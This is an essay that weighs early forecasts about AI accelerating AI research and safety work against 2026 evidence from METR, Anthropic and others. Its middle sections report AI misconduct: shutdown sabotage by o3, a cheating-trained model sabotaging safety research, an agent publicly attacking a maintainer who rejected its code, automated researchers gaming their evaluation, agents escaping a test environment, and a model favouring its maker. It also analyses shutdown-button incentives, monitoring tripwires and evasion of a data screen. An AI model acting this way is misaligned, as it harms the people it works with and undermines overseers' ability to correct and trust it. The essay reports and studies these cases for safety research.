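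Even if coding took no time, the team would be only 1.67 times as fast. To double the team's speed, AI that works ten times faster would have to do about 56 percent of the work, including some of the six weeks that aren't spent coding.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A team that can produce code with almost no effort might write programs that spot a hopeless experiment before it uses much computing time, and so save more than the formula suggests. But it might also produce more code than anyone can check, or start so many experiments that they all wait for the same chips.

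Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined what would happen if AI took over the whole research process. Each improvement in software tends to take more effort than the last because good ideas get harder to find. Progress can still speed up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles how well the software performs on the same chips, because the better software then supplies more than enough extra researchers for the next improvement. Forethought thought the evidence showed this might well be the case. It considered whether training time and the cost of experiments could slow progress, and found ways around both.

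This is a serious argument for something close to Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion, but it assumes AI that can replace researchers. With AI below human level, the work that people still have to do limits how much research speeds up, and researchers can find out how much of that work is left only by measuring it.

### How much faster AI makes developers

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to find but one of the least informative. Google reported in late 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and in 2026 the figure was half. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. But if a programmer spends all morning tracking down a fault and then accepts a one-line correction from an AI, the AI has written all the new code while saving the programmer perhaps a minute.

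METR published a much better test in July 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Otherwise, they might have used AI mainly for the tasks that suited it, which would have made any comparison misleading.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Instead, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, and even afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

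These developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average and knew the code far better than any model did, so the result may not apply to people working on unfamiliar code. The tools also date from early 2025. The experiment is stronger evidence that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, which matters because companies often rely on staff estimates. Anthropic, for example, has reported that the heaviest AI users among its staff estimated a median gain of twofold and an average gain of more than threefold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before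 it could do all of it.

METR had meanwhile repeated its experiment with more developers and newer tools, as part of a wider effort to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that developers who returned from the first study now took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took about 4 percent less, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR suspected that the real gain was larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and AI presumably helped a lot with those tasks. This reluctance was making it hard to run a fair comparison.

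Faster progress by itself doesn't show that AI is helping. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that since 2024, the length of task that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every 3.5 months instead of every seven, or growing roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The change began before METR's first experiment, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, so AI assistance probably doesn't explain much of it. Anthropic likewise attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people responsible, who said the models they had at the time hadn't helped significantly.

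### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct measurement comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined the company's internal data on model performance, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei called for an industry slowdown during the same weeks. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

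METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest set of figures.

| Way of estimating | Speed compared with the earlier period |
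|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| True values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to about 3 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at the old speed. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean its acceleration is somewhat overstated, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

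METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the original pace.

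The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of what that requires. If progress keeps pace with research, and AI makes the work it helps with ten times faster, it must be helping with about half of the work. If it makes that work only three times faster, the share must be two thirds. Programming alone is unlikely to account for that much, so if the estimate is right, AI was probably also helping with other parts of the research.

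The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may well have been slower.

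Anthropic had been more reassuring in its public risk report that August, writing that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which differs from two by far less than the uncertainty in any of these numbers. The public wording was literally true, but it suggested that the speedup was comfortably below two, which the private estimates didn't support.

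The wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Who made it | Score |
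|---|---|---|
| AI will help with AI research before it reaches human level | All of them, in some form | Held |
| Developers will use a fledgling AGI as a programmer | Tallinn | Held |
| Teams of people and computers will surpass people before computers do so alone | Karnofsky | Partly held |
| The helper will need goals | Yudkowsky | Partly held |
| Useful pieces will come early, and people can test them freely | Amodei | Partly held |
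| AI weaker than people will have no huge impact on AI research | Steinhardt | Partly held |
| Commercial AI will stay well below human levels of abstraction | Yudkowsky | Failed |
| Progress will be gradual and widely shared | Hanson | Partly held |
| A sudden jump will separate commercial AI from superintelligence | Yudkowsky | Not yet testable |

The prediction that AI below human level would speed up AI research came true most clearly, but it is the weakest evidence of anyone's judgement because nobody disputed it. Tallinn deserves more credit for his version. Companies that want to build AGI now routinely have each generation of models help to program the next, and treat this as one of the technology's best uses.

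Karnofsky was right about AI research, where companies of people using AI became faster while people still ran the process. But his claim covered "any given domain", and Go is a counterexample. In 2015 the best Go programs were too weak to help a top professional much, and two years later they were so strong that a professional had little to add.

Whether Yudkowsky's claim about goals holds depends on what counts as help. Compilers and early chatbots helped programmers without pursuing goals. The large gains of 2026 came with agents that accept a task, choose their own steps and work until they finish. These agents are much closer to the helper Yudkowsky described, but their tasks come from the user, and he had in mind a system whose own goals would guide the design.

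Amodei correctly expected useful help to arrive gradually. He seems to have imagined separate parts, such as a vision system, that engineers could test one at a time and later combine. Developers instead built a series of complete, general models, each somewhat more capable than the last. They can test each model extensively, but the results are less reassuring than he hoped if the model recognises that it is being tested.

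Steinhardt's claim looked right for a decade. It still holds so far if it means only that AI below human level would not make research many times faster, but not if it means that the effect would stay small, given the doubled pace at a leading company. Even the weaker version may soon be wrong, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Yudkowsky's expectation about abstraction was wrong, since commercial developers' models have already solved famous open problems in mathematics. This also weakens his case for a jump, which he based on a gap between commercial AI and human-level concepts. A jump could still come, and Forethought argues for a similar conclusion without relying on that gap.

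Hanson has the better record so far. Progress has been fast but continuous, it has required enormous computing power, and several companies have stayed close in capability. However, the companies share less than he expected. For example, Anthropic's redactions were meant to stop its advances from spreading.

### What a jump would look like

A doubled pace is not yet the jump that Yudkowsky predicted. In the chain-reaction sum, a rise from 1 to 1.8 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.44, well below 1, the value at which growth has no limit. This comparison is very crude, because *r* can rise with every new model. The time that successive improvements take would be a better indicator.

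Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every four months, and that AI then makes research twice as fast. If the measure now doubles every two months and stays at that rate, progress is faster but still steady. In an explosion, each doubling would shorten the next. If the doublings took four months, two months, one month and so on, then all of them together, however many there were, would fit into eight months:

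4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8.

Physical limits would eventually stop the intervals from shrinking, but if three or four in a row got shorter on the same measure, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

An industry's total revenue can grow faster each year even when no company's growth speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) noticed that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. The total's growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold, although neither company has sped up. A convincing test of acceleration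 has to follow the same developer on the same kind of task.

It also has to allow for computing power, because a company that suddenly buys five times as many chips may improve quickly without any help from AI. Yudkowsky's version in particular requires one developer to get so far ahead that competitors couldn't catch up by copying its methods or buying more hardware. METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers might be an early sign of such a gap, or might only reflect how different companies tune their models to benchmarks.

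AI could speed up research several times over while people still did a small but necessary part of the work, so waiting for AI to do all the research by itself would be a poor test. Outsiders might also notice the speedup late. Yudkowsky wanted disasters that people could plot on neat charts. By 2026 there were charts of AI ability, but companies held the most informative data about the research behind it and had commercial and safety reasons to keep that data private.

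## Did AI help reach safety research in time?

Karnofsky expected AI tools to speed up safety research along with everything else, and this was his strongest argument against the Singularity Institute's early work. On the phone in May 2011, he told Tallinn that building safety tools so soon was like trying to "design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn answered that doing nothing would be much worse, even if it was the wrong time. Karnofsky added in mid-June, in emails the two published, that by the time such early knowledge mattered, a team of people with narrow AI could probably produce it far more efficiently.

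On 21 June Tallinn replied that such a team was possible, but that Karnofsky couldn't just postulate it, just as he couldn't postulate an asteroid strike that afternoon. Tallinn wanted a plausible account of how the team would come about, and said that the narrow AI developers he had talked to were usually unaware of the safety problem. Karnofsky answered the same day that there were many plausible scenarios, including one in which somebody builds a "philosopher AI" that can only do philosophy, but does it better than any person. The next day he called it "overwhelmingly likely" that a team of people and narrow AIs would make the institute's work moot before anyone developed AGI.

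At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he thought the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". He was claiming that experiments on real systems would beat theory and that help from AI would come soon enough. The first claim could be true even if the help came too late.

### Building safety in from the start

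Yudkowsky thought that waiting for a real system to experiment on was dangerous in itself. In MIRI's transcript, he says he knows of no technique for turning a powerful mind "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. He thought people might reuse pieces of a finished system but probably couldn't add Friendliness to the whole. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees choose a different architecture from the beginning.

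Yudkowsky's reason was that events in the world can expose errors in an AI's beliefs but not in its goals. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the undamaged parts of the system can detect the error. But if an accident changes a tenth of its goals, nothing that happens in the world will reveal the problem to the rest of the system because, in his words, "reality doesn't bite back". An AI that keeps rewriting itself risks such an accident with each rewrite.

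Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work, he thought, but would require persuading everyone to build AI that way.

Developers have mostly done what Yudkowsky advised against. They first train a network to predict all kinds of text, including cruel and dishonest text, and then teach it to behave well. This has worked better than his argument suggested. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans for 80,000 Hours, reports that Evans regards today's helpful chatbots as a success for existing methods, though he thinks they are nowhere near reliable enough for AGI. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore already wrong about ordinary chatbots, but it cannot yet be tested for the superintelligence he had in mind.

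Steinhardt's scale describes current practice well. Some safety work now happens earlier in development. For example, one method in Anthropic's list of recent research confines dangerous knowledge to one part of a network so that developers can remove it after training. Bengio's Scientist AI is at the far end of the scale because it changes the data and the training from the beginning.

A 2025 Anthropic experiment also gives some evidence on whether anything corrects a bad goal. Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, and the model became misaligned in other ways too. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans recounts that when the researchers had the model help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Yudkowsky would have expected that nothing inside the model would correct the bad lesson, and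 nothing did. But he had pictured one part of the goals changing while the rest stayed the same, and here one bad habit spread to many kinds of behaviour. Evans thinks narrow training in good behaviour may spread in the same way, which would help people who add safety late.

### Teaching goals without writing them down

At the meeting, Steinhardt predicted that commercial developers would look for ways to give AI goals that were too complicated to specify by hand. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt first said he didn't know of anyone, then remembered some research on learning what drivers want. Yudkowsky said, "I believe that's still going to be true in 30 years."

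It took four. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without ever defining one. They repeatedly showed a person two short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A network then learned to give each clip a score *r*, so that

P(the person prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

For example, if clip *A* scores 2 points more than clip *B*, the person should prefer *A* about 88 percent of the time. The robot practised to raise its score, and about 900 comparisons were enough. OpenAI later used the same method to turn text predictors into chatbots. The outcome matched Steinhardt's forecast, not Yudkowsky's.

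Yudkowsky did better at predicting how the method would go wrong. He said that if an AI learns the category of things people approve of, that category will include "all the ways you fool humans". Chatbots trained on people's ratings do tend to flatter their users, a failure researchers call sycophancy.

This episode is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that experiments would beat theory. The comparisons worked because the researchers could watch the robot fall over and adjust the training. The claim has held so far, since nearly all the methods that make AI systems behave better came from experiments. It is less certain for future systems, because an experiment is less informative if the AI recognises it as one.

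### The Löbian obstacle

Christiano had also worked on MIRI's kind of theory, including a problem that Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle. The problem is whether an AI can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does.

Suppose that an AI takes an action only if it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe, and that it wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same axioms. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the axioms prove is true. Write □*P* for "the axioms prove *P*". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement *P*,

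if the axioms prove (□*P* → *P*), then they prove *P*.

The AI can therefore have this assurance only about statements it could have proved anyway, which defeats the purpose of delegating. It can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with even weaker axioms, and so on.

Christiano proposed giving up certainty. A system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can avoid the paradox if its estimates of them are allowed a tiny error. In 2016 MIRI researchers took this much further with "logical induction", a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A reasoner that uses it learns to trust its own future beliefs. This was probably MIRI's most admired result, but the procedure is far too slow for practical use.

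Each generation of models now helps to build the next, so developers face the practical version of the problem. They deal with it by testing the new model, which doesn't require Löb's theorem. Karnofsky was right that this piece of theory would not matter much, but he deserves little more credit than Yudkowsky, who told the meeting that the obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky valued it because it was "crisp and mathy, and people can work on it". Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it wasn't a big obstacle, but had assumed he meant it was a small obstacle rather than an irrelevant one.

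### The shutdown button

Yudkowsky's other example at the meeting has held up much better. He asked for a design for an AI that pursues a goal, can rewrite its own code, and has no incentive to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt said he would be somewhat surprised if known techniques didn't already solve this. He suggested running the AI on a machine that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it was a fact about the machine, not the mind running on it. He said that mind would build itself a new machine without the button as soon as it could. He wanted an agent that is stacking red blocks as high as possible, sees a person reaching for the button, and doesn't put its own hand in the way.

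Suppose an agent will stack 100 blocks if it keeps working and 10 if you press its shutdown button, and you are 50 percent likely to press it. The agent expects to stack 55 blocks if it leaves you alone and 100 if it stops you from pressing the button, so it stops you. If you give it a bonus worth less than 90 blocks for being shut down, it still stops you. If the bonus is worth more than 90, it presses the button itself or frightens you into pressing it. At exactly 90 it is indifferent, but has no reason to keep the button working. MIRI studied fixes like this in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and found none that fully worked.

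Researchers at Berkeley found a partial answer the following year, which was to make the agent unsure of what you want. Suppose that it is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to you and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it waits and you stop it whenever the action is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the agent has an incentive to keep the button working. The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain about what you want, or if you often press the button by mistake.

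In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a version of this test on real models. A model worked through simple mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow it, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that o3 stopped resisting when it was clearly told that the shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests the model was trying to finish its task rather than preserve itself. That is only partly reassuring, since Yudkowsky's block-stacker has no goal of surviving either.

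More recent tests cover a wider range of behaviour. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers to see how far agents would go against the people they worked for or with. It cites a real case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected an AI agent's code. The agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Nobody had tried to shut the agent down, but as with a shutdown, a person's decision was keeping it from its goal.

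People can still switch off today's models, usually with something like Steinhardt's mechanism. Yudkowsky's worry about a machine without the button is now also a practical question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a trial assessment of the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run outside their developer's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

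### Who made the theory moot?

The questions from 2011 to 2013 have lasted better than the theory. In 2011, for example, Tallinn asked for "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would watch an AGI without it noticing and shut it down if it misbehaved. Developers' monitoring systems now do part of this job, although models often notice them. But hardly any of the mathematics is in use, and Anthropic's list is mostly experiments on language models, such as testing lie detectors on models that researchers have made dishonest.

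MIRI gave up on its research programme before AI could overtake it. In 2017 it began a new, mostly private line of work, and in late 2020 it said this had largely failed. By 2024 its leaders doubted that anyone's alignment research would succeed in time. They made public warnings and policy their priority, and stopped supporting the team that had continued the mathematical work. Soares, who had co-written *Corrigibility*, was still warning the public in March 2026, in an interview for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

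Karnofsky's claim that the early theory would be moot was partly right, but the shutdown problem is still relevant. His reason was wrong, because no philosopher AI overtook MIRI's work. Parts of the theory became moot because developers built AI in a way it didn't describe, and researchers switched to studying those systems before the systems could do much research themselves. Amodei was closer in the 2011 phone call, when he suggested that Google or Facebook might soon have insights that changed people's view of intelligent systems. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models.

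### AI as a safety researcher

AI has since begun to do safety research, and not only to assist with it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that help to build their successors could give safety researchers the same kind of boost. The test problem was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Researchers usually score a method by

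gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one could reach 90, a method that gets the strong model to 75 has recovered half the gap. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), nine Claude agents worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97 percent of the gap, compared with 23 percent for human researchers. The agents cost $18,000 in total, or $400 per agent per day. They also tried to game the evaluation in four ways.

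In August Anthropic gave automated researchers the more practical job of reducing ten common failures, such as deception and sycophancy, through further training. It measured how much of the distance between a model's original score and a perfect one each method closed. The best automated method beat ideas from experienced researchers and worked on a model 4.5 times as large. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the results "early positive signals" and says the training may have damaged abilities that Anthropic didn't measure. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a serious gap because developers rely heavily on such training.

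AI can also look for weaknesses in existing protections. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude test a screen for harmful training data. With enough attempts, Claude found material that passed the screen but still made a small research model misaligned. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the screen, but it exposed a possible gap that developers can now work on. The researchers hope that using more computing power will eventually increase confidence in safety without more hours from human experts.

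All three experiments had a score that a computer could calculate. Much of safety research has no such score, because nobody knows how to measure whether an AI will behave well in a situation that has never occurred. Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes a less successful attempt, in which a safety team built a system to speed up its own research. The system didn't make the researchers more productive, but it taught them some of the ways automated research goes wrong.

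An AI that does safety research also has to be trustworthy. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that companies increasingly let models work on safety by themselves, so a misaligned model could do great damage by sabotaging that work. The model that had learned to cheat is a small example. Bias could be harder to spot than sabotage. Qureshi describes a test in which Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A model with that bias might also rate its maker's safety work too generously.

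### Soon enough?

Many people in AI safety came to rely on something close to Karnofsky's 2011 argument. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a three-part essay, describes the plan as its author understood it in 2024. Researchers would buy time, make AI safe enough to do useful work, and then use that work to solve the harder problems. Methods for controlling the AI only had to work until models could double or triple the pace of research. People put the least effort into deciding how to turn the AI's work into solutions, and many hoped to "wing it". One reader objected that only part of the field had this plan.

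*Have we already lost?* reported that its author had become more pessimistic about the timing by 2026, because AI was improving quickly and the more ambitious research programmes had mostly not paid off. But improvised methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. The paper also cited the absence of deliberate sabotage inside AI companies as encouraging. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, which weakens the point, although they were looking for test answers and not trying to sabotage the company.

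Faster safety research isn't enough if everything else speeds up too. Suppose that at the old pace, safety research needs *S* years to be ready for AGI and developers need *C* years to build it. If AI makes the first *b* times faster and the second *a* times faster, safety is ready first only if

*S*/*b* < *C*/*a*.

If *S* is 20 years and *C* is 10, doubling both speeds cuts *S* to 10 years and *C* to 5, so safety still comes too late. Safety research would have to speed up more than twice as much as the rest of AI research. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at about double the earlier pace, but the experiments on automated safety research don't give a comparable figure for the whole safety field.

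Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he would be keener on an open research field if he could picture everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Christiano's method of using human comparisons to teach AI what people want also helped make chatbots a huge business.

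The best evidence on the current level of risk comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these, which Karnofsky helped write in October 2025, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

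Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on a series of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and others are that various kinds of hidden misalignment are "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". In 2013, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt argued about whether statistical tests could ever give 90 percent confidence in a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky wanted 99.99999 percent. Even for today's much weaker models, the report gives the likelihood of its main claims in words instead of numbers. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

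METR examined this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

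Some AI help has reached safety researchers before AGI, as Karnofsky expected. No one can yet test whether it came soon enough. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic suggests that the answer depends on the next few generations of models. Each generation is likely to be more capable than the last, so safeguards and alignment training will have to provide the assurance that the models' limited ability provides now.

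## Would scientists, companies and governments rally behind safety?

Somebody has to pay for those safeguards, and companies have to wait for them even when a competitor might not. At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it would be relatively easy to get influential people to support this kind of caution, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard.

Karnofsky was reasoning from how governments treat dangerous technology in general. He said that once you tell them a technology could have military or national security implications, it is "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up". He didn't name specific cases, but said that people had in the past agreed not to do certain things with a technology until they were ready, often with the government taking control of it.

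Yudkowsky wasn't sure that it "could be done at all". In MIRI's transcript, he ranks dangers from easiest to hardest for people to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and the problem of Friendly AI. He thought governments could understand the dangers up to engineered viruses, but not the last two. Amodei gave them more credit on biology. He believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

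They also argued about the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions. Roosevelt paid attention, which Yudkowsky thought "totally wouldn't happen nowadays". Amodei answered that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and received $100 million, then admitted that this was true only "in a metaphorical sense". Yudkowsky accepted that politicians might find that kind of money if well-known AI experts told them the country needed AI to fend off terrorists, but he was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to them.

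Yudkowsky then described a theory he didn't share, that there would be a "watershed moment" when people agreed that AI was imminent and everyone started to take its dangers seriously. Amodei said he had offered that theory himself. Karnofsky called it "maybe true", but thought MIRI could do a lot of good before then by raising the subject's profile among the right academics. Yudkowsky preferred to extrapolate from the present: "This is what I see. I assume it will continue to be that way."

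These claims need separate scores for attention, agreement and binding action, because people may pay attention to a danger without agreeing that it is serious, or agree that it is serious without accepting enforceable rules.

### Muehlhauser's doubts about elites

A few months earlier, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser had set out a rough argument for hope, though he did not endorse it. He credited its structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk.

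1. If visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids.
2. Visible signals are likely, because performance in fields such as speech and vision mostly improves smoothly.
3. If elites take safety measures, things will go well, partly because early AI systems can help to solve the safety problems.

Muehlhauser doubted every step of the argument: he wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that there was a more than 10 percent chance of no visible signals, and that the safety measures would probably be insufficient. Even moderate doubts at each step make the whole argument weak. If signals are 90 percent likely, a response to them is 70 percent likely, and the response has a 50 percent chance of being good enough, the chance of success by this route is about 32 percent (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5). In a follow-up, *Elites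 and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not".

He also wanted historical evidence. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, looked for past dangers that resembled AGI. A good comparison would be a threat that arrives at an unpredictable time, that people have little experience with, and that policy-makers have strong personal reasons to prevent. Climate change was a poor match on the last point because most of its harm falls on people in poor countries.

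The financial crisis of 2008 was a better match. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, who still failed to prevent it. Senior officials had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born when she warned about excessive borrowing. Some of the risks were outside every agency's remit, so people could assume somebody else would deal with them. Sinick called the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI successfully.

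Sinick had examined only a few cases, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions from them. The ozone layer, a case he hadn't finished, might have been evidence for the opposite view. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroy it, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Sinick himself was optimistic about AI. He argued in *Elites and AI* that even people who don't care about the distant future have reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them.

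Two other forecasts in that collection are specific enough to compare with events. Christiano expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that AI able to compete with people across the board was coming. He thought governments and researchers would then worry more about safety. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites to slow down AI progress", which would probably come too late to make a difference.

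### Why a race can continue when everyone sees the danger

Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, hoped that self-interest would lead people to cooperate on safety. She said that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first, but nobody would benefit from an AI that kills everyone. The economist James Miller thought self-interest would discourage countries and companies from cooperating. He imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly.

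Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two rivals moving at the same speed are equally likely to win, but if only one of them hurries, it wins 90 percent of the time. The chance of a catastrophe, which counts as 0 for both, is 5 percent if neither hurries, 15 percent if one does and 25 percent if both do. On average, you can then expect:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
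|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 57 | 23.8 |
| You go fast | 78.2 | 45 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, you gain 21.2 by going fast, whatever your rival does. Your rival reasons the same way, so you each end up with 45 when you could have had 57.

The trap disappears if the racers fear the catastrophe enough. Suppose that it costs each of them *L* instead of counting as 0. Going fast adds 10 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile only if

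0.1 × *L* < 21.2,

or *L* < 212. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than about twice as bad as winning would be good should go slowly, even if the rival doesn't. But if the racers believe that hurrying adds only 1 point to the risk, the catastrophe has to be about 30 times as bad before they slow down. Salamon and Miller could therefore both be right, about people with different beliefs. It also means that getting attention isn't enough. Two companies can both talk about safety constantly and still race, because each thinks its own haste adds little to the danger.

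Miller had an even bleaker argument about private investors. If an AI project would make its investors rich if it succeeded but would more likely fail and destroy the world, an investor might as well put everything into it, since their savings would be worthless if it failed. This argument works for small investors, who can't affect whether the project goes ahead, but it is weaker for the few who are rich enough to decide that.

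### From about 30 people to more than 1,000

When Karnofsky said in 2013 that safety should become a field like string theory, hardly anyone was working on it. *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016) says that Yudkowsky complained in 2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on the risk AI poses to human survival, and calls the complaint somewhat plausible. The whole field spent $1.75 million that year, almost all of it at MIRI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme.

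| Year | People, in full-time equivalents | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No count | $1.75 million spent |
| 2015 | About 30 to 50 | $3.3 million spent |
| 2016 | No count | $6.6 million spent |
| 2022 | About 400 | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | About $570 million donated |
| 2026 | No count | Up to $1.85 billion in expected donations |

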